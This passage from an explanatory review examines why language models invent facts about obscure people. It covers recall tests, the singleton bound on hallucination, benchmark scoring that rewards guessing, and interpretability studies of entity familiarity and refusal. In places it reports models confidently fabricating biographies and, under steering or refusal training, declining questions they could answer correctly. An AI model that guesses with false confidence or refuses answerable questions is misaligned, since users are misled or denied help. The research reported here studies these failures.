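| GPT-5 | 4.8% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |

The two Gemma models behave as the capacity account predicts. The 1-billion-parameter model failed to encode most of the facts, while the 27-billion-parameter model encoded about three quarters. The strongest models, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models, encoded 95–98%, so a larger model could add very little on this test. Yet when they answer without thinking, they fail to recall 25–33% of the facts (26–34% in the paper's detailed results).

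Rarity reduces recall more than encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Of all the rare facts, the model had not encoded 5.5%, and had encoded but could not recall without thinking about 35%.

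The measured size of the recall problem depends partly on the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded after one success out of two but as known only after four out of four. By that standard, GPT-5 failed to recall about 35% of its encoded facts. The figure drops to 17% when only the two questions that follow the order of the original text count, so about half of the apparent failures come from the reverse questions. Those failures still matter, since users may well know the bassist and want the band, but the 35% figure is not the chance of a wrong answer to an ordinary question.

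The encoding test may also somewhat overcount encoded facts. A passage of about a hundred words narrows the possible answers, so a strong model might sometimes guess the missing name. The researchers tried to exclude guessable facts and found the same broad pattern when they required nearly every attempt to succeed.

### Why thinking helps

With thinking switched on, the models trained for it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and fewer than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. That difference is hard to explain if thinking only produces more guesses or works facts out from other facts. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare encoded facts and 11 on popular ones, so thinking also narrowed the gap between them.

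In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons why reasoning helps a model recall even a single fact, such as a bassist's name. Some of the benefit comes from extra computation. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on one set of factual questions was 20.6% without reasoning and 26.2% when they replaced its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Very long repetitions helped less, and no amount of repetition matched real reasoning.

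The rest comes from recalling related facts. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining list with reasoning switched off. The list alone recovered most of the benefit. This fits WikiProfile's result, because the model is in effect writing itself a passage like the one it learned from. For example, to recall where a band first played, it might first state the city the band came from.

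The method is risky for questions about obscure people because the model has to produce the related facts from memory too. Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning containing an invented fact was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. A model that knows little about a person has few true facts to start from, so it may invent a career and then derive a birthplace from it.

Current reasoning models may not use thinking as well as they could to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four of them with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. It concluded that by default they do not recall facts as well as they can, although they do not need the instruction for mathematics. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can improve their recall.

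Thinking does not always help, however. In Smith and colleagues' study, it lowered reference quality from 0.227 to 0.174 for Qwen3 14B and from 0.285 to 0.213 for Qwen3 32B, but raised it from 0.054 to 0.107 for the smaller Qwen3 8B. The runs also used different sampling settings, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to expect thinking to help with every kind of rare detail.

### Facts outside Wikipedia

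One objection to WikiProfile is that its rare facts are not very rare. They all come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, and developers tend to favour Wikipedia as training text. Calderon and colleagues selected facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that even small models would have something to recall. They also dropped questions when a web search did not lead to a single clear answer, and they describe the remaining facts as relatively prominent. A retired postmaster with one obituary would not have been included. Page views are also a poor way to rank obscure subjects, so even the least viewed fifth may include facts that appeared many times in the training text.

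Li's test covers more obscure facts, and its results look different. Thinking helped most at the middle levels of obscurity and not at all at the seventh and hardest, where the best models answered only 22–28% of the questions. This suggests that the models hadn't stored most of those facts, since thinking should have recovered some of them if they had. The evidence is not conclusive, because the seventh level consists of questions that a very strong model had already failed, and thinking doesn't recover every stored fact. Models can also have trouble recalling quite obscure facts that they have stored. At the sixth level, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 16.5% of the questions without thinking and 46.4% with it.

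Li also asked models to name the research field of each of 345 computer scientists and give one verifiable fact about them, such as a paper or an employer. On average, models succeeded 59% of the time for researchers with at least 10,000 citations and 7% of the time for those with fewer than 100. The averages cover 140 models, many of them small, so they understate how well the best ones do. Still, most people have left behind much less text than a computer scientist with 50 citations.

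Evidence from inside small models supports this. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on PopQA, the 2022 test of obscure subjects. When a model failed, they checked whether the first token of the correct answer was stronger in its intermediate layers than the first tokens of up to eight wrong answers of the same type. Depending on the method, it was stronger in 23–43% of failures. A control trained on random labels gave 10–15%, so chance accounts for part of that. Even when the researchers artificially strengthened the correct first token, the models completed the full answer correctly in only 30–38% of the failures. Some of these errors are clearly failures of recall, but most showed no sign of the correct answer.

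At least in the strongest models, the recall account therefore fits the better-documented among rarely mentioned subjects, such as minor bands, small towns and people with little-read encyclopedia biographies. For these subjects, thinking before answering or better training could correct many errors without a larger model. Small models fail to encode many of the same facts, so they would benefit from more parameters.

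For people with a handful of mentions and no article, the capacity account fits better, though "capacity" is a slightly misleading word. By Smith and colleagues' reasoning, the signal is too weak relative to the noise around it, and a larger model helps by lowering the noise. Some future model could therefore recall Maren Oldquist's birthplace, but nobody has shown how large it would need to be. Calderon and colleagues designed their procedure to run on other collections of text, at a cost of about $500 for a leading model, and running it on local newspapers or obituaries known to be in the training data would test this directly. If a fact was never in the training data, a model can only infer it or guess it, however many parameters it has or however long it thinks.

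## Why does training teach a model to guess about rare facts?

A model that hasn't learned a woman's birthplace could say that it doesn't know, but after pretraining alone it will usually name a town. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a statistical explanation. People constantly write down details that appear nowhere else. A model that predicts text well has learned how common such statements are, so it produces them at about the same rate, but it can't ensure that they are true.

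Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews praised it. Such sentences are ordinary, and a phone keyboard that helps somebody type one is working as intended. But if a program makes up a sentence like this, the sentence is almost certainly false.

### The conditions of the theorem

Kalai and Vempala use the word "factoid" for an arbitrary, plausible piece of information that is either true or false. "Arbitrary" means that the facts in the training data don't help determine which of the missing factoids are true. The sandwich and a birthday are both arbitrary. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, because a model can learn the rule behind it, and the theorem gives no reason to expect errors about it.

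The other central term is calibration. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. Kalai and Vempala extend this to generated statements. A model is calibrated if, for any probability *z*, the statements it generates with probability about *z* each make up, on average, a share *z* of the statements in naturally occurring text. Miscalibration runs from 0 to 1 and measures roughly how much probability one would have to move to make the model calibrated.

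The theorem assumes ideal training data: *n* documents that come independently from an unchanging source, with at most one factoid each and no falsehoods. It also assumes that false factoids far outnumber true ones, and that after training no unseen factoid is more likely than another to be true or to turn up in text. Then, for any learning algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%,

rate of false statements ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 *F*/*H* − 7/√*n*

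where *F* is the number of true factoids and *H* the number of false ones. *M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by *n*. Kalai and Vempala call these facts monofacts, and later papers call them singletons.

### A thousand statements about birthdays

Suppose that a training set consists of 1,000 short statements about birthdays.

| Whom the statements are about | People | Statements per person | Statements |
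|---|---|---|---|
| Famous people | 10 | 60 | 600 |
| People with a little coverage | 75 | 2 | 150 |
| People with a single obituary or notice | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| People whose birthday the text gives as unknown | 50 | 1 | 50 |

The 200 people in the third row are the singletons. The singleton rate is their number divided by the number of statements, not the number of people, so it is 200/1,000, or 20%. Of the 285 people whose birthday the corpus gives, 70% are singletons, but the bound doesn't use that figure. Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem in 2025. Their introduction loosely refers to 20% of "birthday facts" appearing once, but their definition divides by all training examples, including those that say "I don't know".

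Singletons matter because we can use them to estimate how likely the next observation is to be something new, by a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If we pick one of the 1,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that it is a singleton, meaning that none of the other 999 contains the same birthday. A 1,001st statement from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that the corpus lacks. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.

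A calibrated model has to reproduce that share, so about one in five of its statements will give a birthday for somebody whose birthday wasn't in its training data. All 365 dates are equally plausible, so 364 out of 365 of these guesses will be wrong, and the error rate is 0.20 × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

These errors are about people whose birthdays are missing from the corpus. The theorem holds even if the model remembers all 200 singletons perfectly, since they are used only to estimate how much the corpus leaves out. Maren Oldquist's birthplace is a singleton because it appears in a single obituary, and a model could still get it right under the theorem. Real models also fail to store or recall such facts, so they can make many more errors than the theorem's minimum.

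### Adding questions and the option to abstain

In the 2023 theorem, the model generates text without a question and cannot abstain. The 2025 version adds both. Each question has a fixed set of possible answers, and chance picks the correct one, with equal probabilities and independently of every other question. The training text answers a given question with some fixed probability and otherwise says "I don't know". A singleton is now a question that the training data answer exactly once, and the singleton rate *s* is the number of singletons divided by *N*, the number of training examples. For any learning algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%,

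error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays) and δ is the miscalibration.

For the thousand statements above, the third term is about 2.4, so the theorem guarantees nothing, although 20% is still a reasonable estimate. With 100 million statements in the same proportions, the lower bound for a calibrated model is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. The 2023 version would still guarantee nothing, because for birthdays 300 *F*/*H* is 300/364, or about 0.82. That version was meant for details such as the sandwich, where false possibilities vastly outnumber true ones.

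The error rate applies when questions come up as often as they do in the training text. It would be higher for a chatbot whose users mostly ask about people that text rarely mentions, such as their neighbours.

Kalai and colleagues prove the bound using a yes-or-no task, in which a classifier has to sort valid statements from an equal number of random errors. Any language model can serve as the classifier if every answer it gives a probability above 1/*E* counts as valid. Apart from the small corrections in the formula, a model's error rate when it generates answers is at least twice its error rate on this task.

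The next step uses the singletons. A model's output cannot depend on answers that its training data never contained, so we can treat those answers as if they were picked at random after training. The classifier therefore does no better than a coin toss on them. If unseen birthdays make up 20% of the text, it misclassifies about 10%, and doubling that gives 20% again.

The miscalibration δ is simpler here than in 2023. It is the difference between the share of the model's own answers to which the model assigns a probability above 1/*E* and the same share for answers in real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if the two shares differed, training could easily improve the model's predictions by multiplying every probability above 1/*E* by the same factor and rescaling.

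The bound is also close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about *s*. It memorises every answer in the training data. For other questions, it abstains as often as abstentions appear in that data and otherwise picks an answer at random.

### Will a larger corpus remove the singletons?

Kalai and Vempala note that in collections that follow a power law, a constant share of entities often appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. More text helps when it repeats facts that had appeared only once, but each new batch of council minutes, for example, also adds facts that nobody will write down again. Developers also delete duplicate documents, which leaves some repeated facts with only one appearance.

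The theorem does not explain why models invent references to books and articles. Authors and indexes repeat a title in many places, so few titles should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suspect that limited model capacity is the cause. Smith and colleagues later found that larger models produce better references, which fits this explanation.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound depends on every unseen statement having the same expected frequency. Without that assumption, the error term grows with the corpus, and for a large enough corpus the theorem no longer guarantees any errors. One might then hope to avoid false statements by collecting more text. The paper also distinguishes the claim that a calibrated model must make some false statements from the claim that it must make them at a rate close to the missing mass.

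The assumption is doubtful for many facts about people. A Danish translator is more likely to come from Copenhagen than from Hobro, and a model can learn that. Kalai and Vempala concede that their conditions may fail for facts with a mild systematic component, and that a model might make fewer false statements about people with predictable habits. The theory therefore applies better to fabrications such as a random birthday than to substitutions such as giving "Copenhagen" as the birthplace of a translator from Hobro.

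They also concede that the minimum error rate might be lower for real documents, which contain many connected facts, and that their measure of calibration is too hard to compute for many models. Nobody can simply put a commercial model's figures into the formula. When Vempala presented the work of Kalai and colleagues in a talk, he called it "entirely theoretical".

### Varying the share of singletons

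Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in models small enough to control. Each fact was a line from IMDb that listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often the facts repeated and trained bigram models, which choose each entry based only on the one before it, on 10,000 lines at a time. Each model then generated 10,000 new lines. As the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false lines rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

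The 50% figure does not contradict the theorem, because miscalibration rose along with the singletons and the bound subtracts miscalibration. But a bigram model picks a film's year from its genre alone, so some of its errors must come from that crudeness and not from missing facts.

Miao and Kearns also gave further training to four older transformer models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. The models again made fewer false statements when the biographies contained fewer singletons.

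The theorem implies that a miscalibrated model may make fewer errors, and Miao and Kearns tested this too. They kept the share of singletons at about 28% and repeated 5% of the training examples ten times during the last third of training. False statements by the smallest T5 model fell by roughly 40%. Miao and Kearns think repetition makes a model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it states them more often and produces fewer doubtful ones. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%.

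The gain also comes mostly from a change in what the model writes about. The measure counts false statements that the model produces without being asked a question. On direct questions about particular people, the T5 model's error rate dipped slightly after the repetition and then returned to about its earlier level, while a model trained without repetition kept improving. The repetition would therefore do little for someone who asks about one obscure person.

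The journal lists the paper's reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology". These match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala, so two people with a stake in the theory probably reviewed this test of it.

### How confident guesses appear during training

The theorem describes a finished model. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked how a model learns facts during training. They invented thousands of people, each with a unique name and six random attributes, including a birth date, a birthplace and an employer. They used sentence templates to turn these into biographies, then trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on them. They tested the model's recall of each person's attributes with sentences it had not seen about that person, so it could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

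The model learned in three phases. It first learned how common each answer was, so it gave everyone the same probability of being born in Shanghai. Its predictions then stopped improving for a long time. It learned who was born where only after this plateau, which lasted about 0.43 × *N*^0.81 training steps for *N* people. Ten times as many people therefore made the plateau about six and a half times as long.

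During the plateau, the model was developing the internal connections that let it use a person's name to predict an attribute. Zucchet and colleagues checked this by training a new model with the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau. Attention patterns determine which earlier words a model uses at each step. The new model had no plateau.

The model left the plateau sooner when some people appeared much more often than others, because it could learn from the frequent ones how to connect names with attributes. The best results came when a person's frequency was proportional to their rank raised to a power between −0.6 and −0.8. The names in the Philippine newspaper followed a power of −0.7, though that may be a coincidence. After the plateau, however, the rarest people limited the model's progress, and equal frequencies worked best. Zucchet and colleagues got even better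 results by training on a small group first and then on everybody. Famous people thus help a model learn how to recall a fact by name, but it still has to learn the facts about each obscure person separately.

They also tested the model on people who were not in the training data. During the plateau, it assigned each possible answer a probability based on how common that answer was, which is the best a model can do for people it has no information about. As soon as it began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to give high probabilities to particular wrong answers about these unfamiliar people. It was still less confident about them than about people it had learned about.

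The singleton argument explains why a model must guess, but not why it would be overconfident in one guess. A calibrated model that knows nothing about someone's birthday would usually give a different date each time it was asked, much as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's. A model that is overconfident about rarely mentioned people may repeat the same wrong date, which makes the answer look reliable.

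Adding the missing people afterwards did not work well either. When Zucchet and colleagues trained the finished model on new people, it lost much of its knowledge of the original ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new training data helped only partly. The model was very small and was trained on artificial text, although the three phases also appeared with other model sizes and designs.

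### Why post-training does not remove the guessing

The bound applies to calibrated models, and a chatbot need not be calibrated. It can avoid the bound by abstaining more often than its training text does. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a database of answers and a calculator that says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would never hallucinate, which they offer as a counterexample to several writers' claim that hallucination is inevitable. They also note that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

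Post-training could therefore teach a model to abstain, and it does so to some extent. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a guess has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

A random guess at a person's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when it lacks the answer.

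A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, the expected score of a guess is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Answering pays only if this is above zero, which means that

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

Suppose a model's best guess for Maren Oldquist's birthplace is Copenhagen, with a 30% chance of being right. The table gives the expected score of that guess and of two safer ones.

| Penalty for an error | Answer only if confidence is above | Score at 30% | Score at 60% | Score at 80% |
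|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

(The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as the 2026 version does.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but it might still score "I don't know" below a fairly good answer with invented details. They do not think more tests for hallucination would solve the problem, because developers would still compare their models mainly on the existing ones. They propose adding a penalty for wrong answers to those tests and stating it in each question, so that a model can guess when errors are harmless and abstain when they are serious.

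The 2026 paper tries this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Kalai and colleagues added a simple safeguard. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered the share of correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers and did not abstain.)

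The experiment supports the claim that ordinary scoring can make a useful safeguard look bad, but it doesn't measure how much of current chatbots' guessing comes from developers' pursuit of high scores. Kalai and colleagues say that tests encourage guessing but don't directly cause hallucinations.

A new scoring rule would also help only if models could judge how likely they are to be right. The instructions stated how sure the models had to be before answering, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is lower than they would have scored by saying "I don't know" to every question.

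## What happens inside a model when it meets an unfamiliar name?

A model needs some internal difference between names it has facts about and names it doesn't in order to decline at the right moments. Researchers have found such a difference in several models, and in a few they can cause or prevent refusals by changing it. But this difference mostly reflects how familiar a name is, and a model can recognise a name without having the requested fact.

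### From a name to an answer

A language model is a stack of layers (48 in the largest GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI). For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called a representation, which each layer updates. One part of a layer processes each token separately, and another part, called attention, moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model predicts the next token from the last token's representation, so a fact about a person has to reach that representation from the person's name.

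Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this route in GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They used about 1,200 prompts for each model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only those it completed correctly.

The early layers build a representation of the subject at the last token of its name. When researchers converted GPT-J's representation of the footballer Joe Montana into words, the strongest ones included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, nearly half of the fifty strongest words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it.

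Attention in the middle layers then carries this information to the end of the sentence, where the model has to answer. When Geva and colleagues blocked the last token from receiving information from the name over several consecutive layers, the probability of the model's answer fell by up to 60%. Information from the words that express the relation, such as "is owned by", reaches the last token somewhat earlier, and blocking it lowered the probability by 35–45%.

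Finally, the upper layers extract the attribute that fits the relation, in this case "Apple". Particular units, called attention heads, perform most of the extraction. The researchers observed it in about 70% of the predictions, so it isn't the only way a model arrives at a fact.

### Features for known and unknown names

What happens when there is little to extract? Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for an answer in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. The individual numbers in a representation are hard to interpret, because each one helps to represent many unrelated things. The researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders, which are small additional networks that learn to rewrite a representation *x* as a sum of directions from a very large dictionary:

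*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each *d* is a direction, each *a* is how strongly that direction is present, and *b* is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for errors in the sum and for every *a* that isn't zero, so it learns to represent each input with only a few directions. Many of these directions, called features, match something a person can name.

The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two of its attributes right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They concede that these labels are rough, because a model can guess some attributes correctly, and an entity whose facts it has encoded but can't recall will count as unknown.

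For each feature, they then subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. To find an unknown-entity feature, they reversed the subtraction. They scored each feature by its weakest result across the four types of entity and chose the highest-scoring ones, which were in the middle layers. The chosen known-entity feature responds to LeBron James and to the film *12 Angry Men*, while the unknown-entity feature responds to Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, and to "20 Angry Men".

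To test whether these features affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model. They strengthened a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the representation:

*x*_new = *x* + α*d*

The unmodified model declined some of the questions. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made it decline almost all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown. When the researchers altered the model's parameters so that no layer could write the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply.

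The autoencoders were trained on the model before post-training, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that the model learns to recognize names during pretraining and that post-training makes refusals depend on that recognition.

The unknown-entity feature also interferes with recall. In the heads that extract attributes, the last token attends more to familiar names than to unfamiliar ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature weakens that attention, even for a famous name, and strengthening the known-entity feature increases it. If a model gets little information from the name "Maren Oldquist" and answers anyway, it relies mainly on the rest of the question, which calls for a town.

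These experiments used a strong push, with α about twice the usual size of the representation, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miss what comes after the phrase. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found that this is a serious problem in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. A push of this kind made most of its wrong answers open like refusals, but only about a third went on to be refusals, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Forcing the opening word without changing the representation worked equally well. In Gemma 2 2B, 87% of such openings became full refusals under a strong push, so the phrase count in that model is probably not far off.

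### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, traced how the features influenced each other, and checked the result by changing those features in the original model.

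One of the researchers' questions was which sport Michael Batkin plays. When the model was only continuing a document, it gave the answer "pickleball". When it was responding as an assistant, its reply was an apology that it had no definitive record of such a sports figure. The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. The user-assistant conversation format activates these features by itself, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the "can't answer" features, and the unfamiliar-name features also seem to be active for any name unless something suppresses them.

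When a name is familiar, as in a question about Michael Jordan, features specific to that person activate more general "known answer" and "known entity" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

The explanation is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, although the explanation suggests it might. The researchers also had to use interventions much stronger than naturally occurring activity. They say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published cases where it worked.

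The same mechanism may explain why models fabricate details about people whose names they only partly recognise. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, it answered that it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the known-answer and known-entity features. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by him too. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, such misfires can happen when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person.

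A new name leaves the default in place, and for a celebrity the model usually has the fact. Maren Oldquist, whose name appears on forty title pages and in one obituary, may fall in between. Her name could be familiar enough to switch off the default even though the model doesn't know her birthplace. Recognizing the name can't correct for this by itself, because each token receives information only from the tokens before it. In a sentence that starts with "Maren Oldquist", the model's representation of her name is the same whether the next words are "was born in" or "worked as".

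The direct evidence is a single example about Karpathy, who is not obscure. But Kazei found something similar when he asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions. The model declined 147 times, always on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions name a year. On 153 questions about obscure older facts, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, it was wrong about two thirds of the time and never declined. Apparently a recent date in the question could prompt the model to decline, but it did not decline just because it lacked a fact.

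### Errors that come from the name and errors detached from it

If a model can treat a name as familiar and still be wrong, its internal activity during some errors should resemble its activity during successful recall. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B with 12,293 unfinished sentences about Wikidata subjects.

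To find out whether a wrong answer depended on the name, the researchers blocked attention to the name and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning that it came from something the model had learned about the subject. Otherwise they called it unassociated. For example, a model might generate the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because so many texts mention the two together. If its output says that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it may have learned nothing about her. "Copenhagen" would be an associated error about Maren Oldquist if it came from her title pages, and "Hobro" would probably be unassociated.

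An error with a shift even slightly below the average counts as detached, so the detached group probably includes some errors that depend partly on the name.

The mix changes greatly with popularity, which the researchers measured by Wikipedia page views. These are the shares of all of LLaMA's answers:

| Answer | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
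| Associated error | 1% | 14% |
| Detached error | 94% | 34% |

Of the model's errors, 99% were detached for the least popular subjects and about 71% for the most popular. So even for well-known subjects, most of this model's errors did not come from a strong wrong association.

Cheang and colleagues then tested five ways of detecting errors. Three used the model's internal activity, one used the probability the model assigned to its answer, and one used only the subject's page views. They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

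The five methods scored 0.86–0.93 on detached errors in LLaMA, but only 0.48–0.69 on associated errors. When the model gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace, its internal activity looks like recall because it is recalling a real association, just not the one that answers the question. An error like this about a famous person can therefore pass every internal check, and finding it requires an outside source.

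The high scores for detached errors are less useful for obscure people than they seem. Page views alone scored 0.87, close to the 0.91–0.93 of the internal methods. Correct answers tend to concern popular subjects and detached errors unpopular ones, so a detector can score well just by measuring how obscure a subject is. Among the least popular subjects, there were 94 detached errors for every five correct answers, so a program that flagged every answer about them would nearly always be right. The scores therefore don't show that a detector could distinguish a correct statement of Maren Oldquist's profession from a wrong statement of her birthplace.

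Training a model to decline runs into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse questions that had produced detached errors. The model then declined 82% of new questions of that type, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of the questions that had produced associated errors.

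### Familiarity or odd spelling?

Many of these experiments use invented names, which may be unusual strings of letters, so a detector could be responding to spelling rather than to missing knowledge. Brzezinka (2026) checks this in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* by adding real but obscure people. He tested four models from Bielik, a family of Polish language models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. He asked each about 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented Polish athletes, and did the same for cities, writers and musicians.

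Before the model produced any answer, he measured how concentrated its activity was. If *a*ᵢ is the activity of neuron *i* in a layer, its share of the total is *p*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ²/Σ*a*ⱼ², and one of his two measures is the sum of the squared shares, Σ*p*ᵢ². It equals 1 when a single neuron has all the activity and 1/1,000 when a thousand neurons share it equally. Unfamiliar names tended to spread the activity more widely. For athletes, the better of the two measures separated the groups as follows:

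| Comparison | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.95–0.98 |
| Famous and obscure but real | 0.97–1.00 |
| Obscure but real and invented | 0.70–0.82 |

Obscure real names were as easy to tell from famous names as invented ones were, which would not happen if the measure were mainly detecting odd spelling. Familiarity must therefore account for most of the difference. If it accounted for all of it, the last row should be close to 0.5. The value is higher partly because the best layer was chosen after seeing the results, which gives about 0.65 on average even with shuffled labels. The rest of the excess could come from spelling, or from the larger models being slightly familiar with the real people.

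A follow-up paper, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), compared twelve models from four families on 1,200 real Polish entities and 240 invented ones. A classifier that saw only the letters of a name distinguished real from invented entities with an AUROC of 0.786. Classifiers that used internal activity scored 0.859–0.934 on the largest model in each family, so spelling explains only part of their accuracy. Extra training on Polish text also made the internal score follow popularity more closely. For one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation with page views rose from 0.19 to 0.36. The spelling of the names had not changed, so this increase must come from what the model had learned.

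Models may hardly distinguish obscure people from nonexistent ones. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models behave much the same way with nonexistent concepts as with rare real ones.

The Bielik models made almost no use of the signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, they declined twice and hedged once. The question asked for a one-sentence answer, which may discourage refusals. But Gemma-4-12B got the same question and declined in all five attempts for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones, so the difference more likely comes from how the developers trained the models to respond.

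Recognition also appeared in models too small to give reliable facts. The smallest Bielik model separated famous from invented athletes almost as well as the largest, but under a strict standard it gave consistently correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, while the largest did so for 19. Models often identified a person correctly and then added something false, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Similarly, Li and Shi's models were better at picking out people they had no information about than at judging how much information they had about others.

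Brzezinka also repeated the steering test on Gemma-4-12B. Pushing the model's activity towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing it towards "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. Without steering, the famous athletes it declined to describe were mostly those its activity marked as less familiar. But refusals depended on more than familiarity. The model declined 52–64% of the time for real people and only 3% for cities, so it may be more likely to invent details about an obscure village than about an obscure person.

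### From small open models to frontier systems

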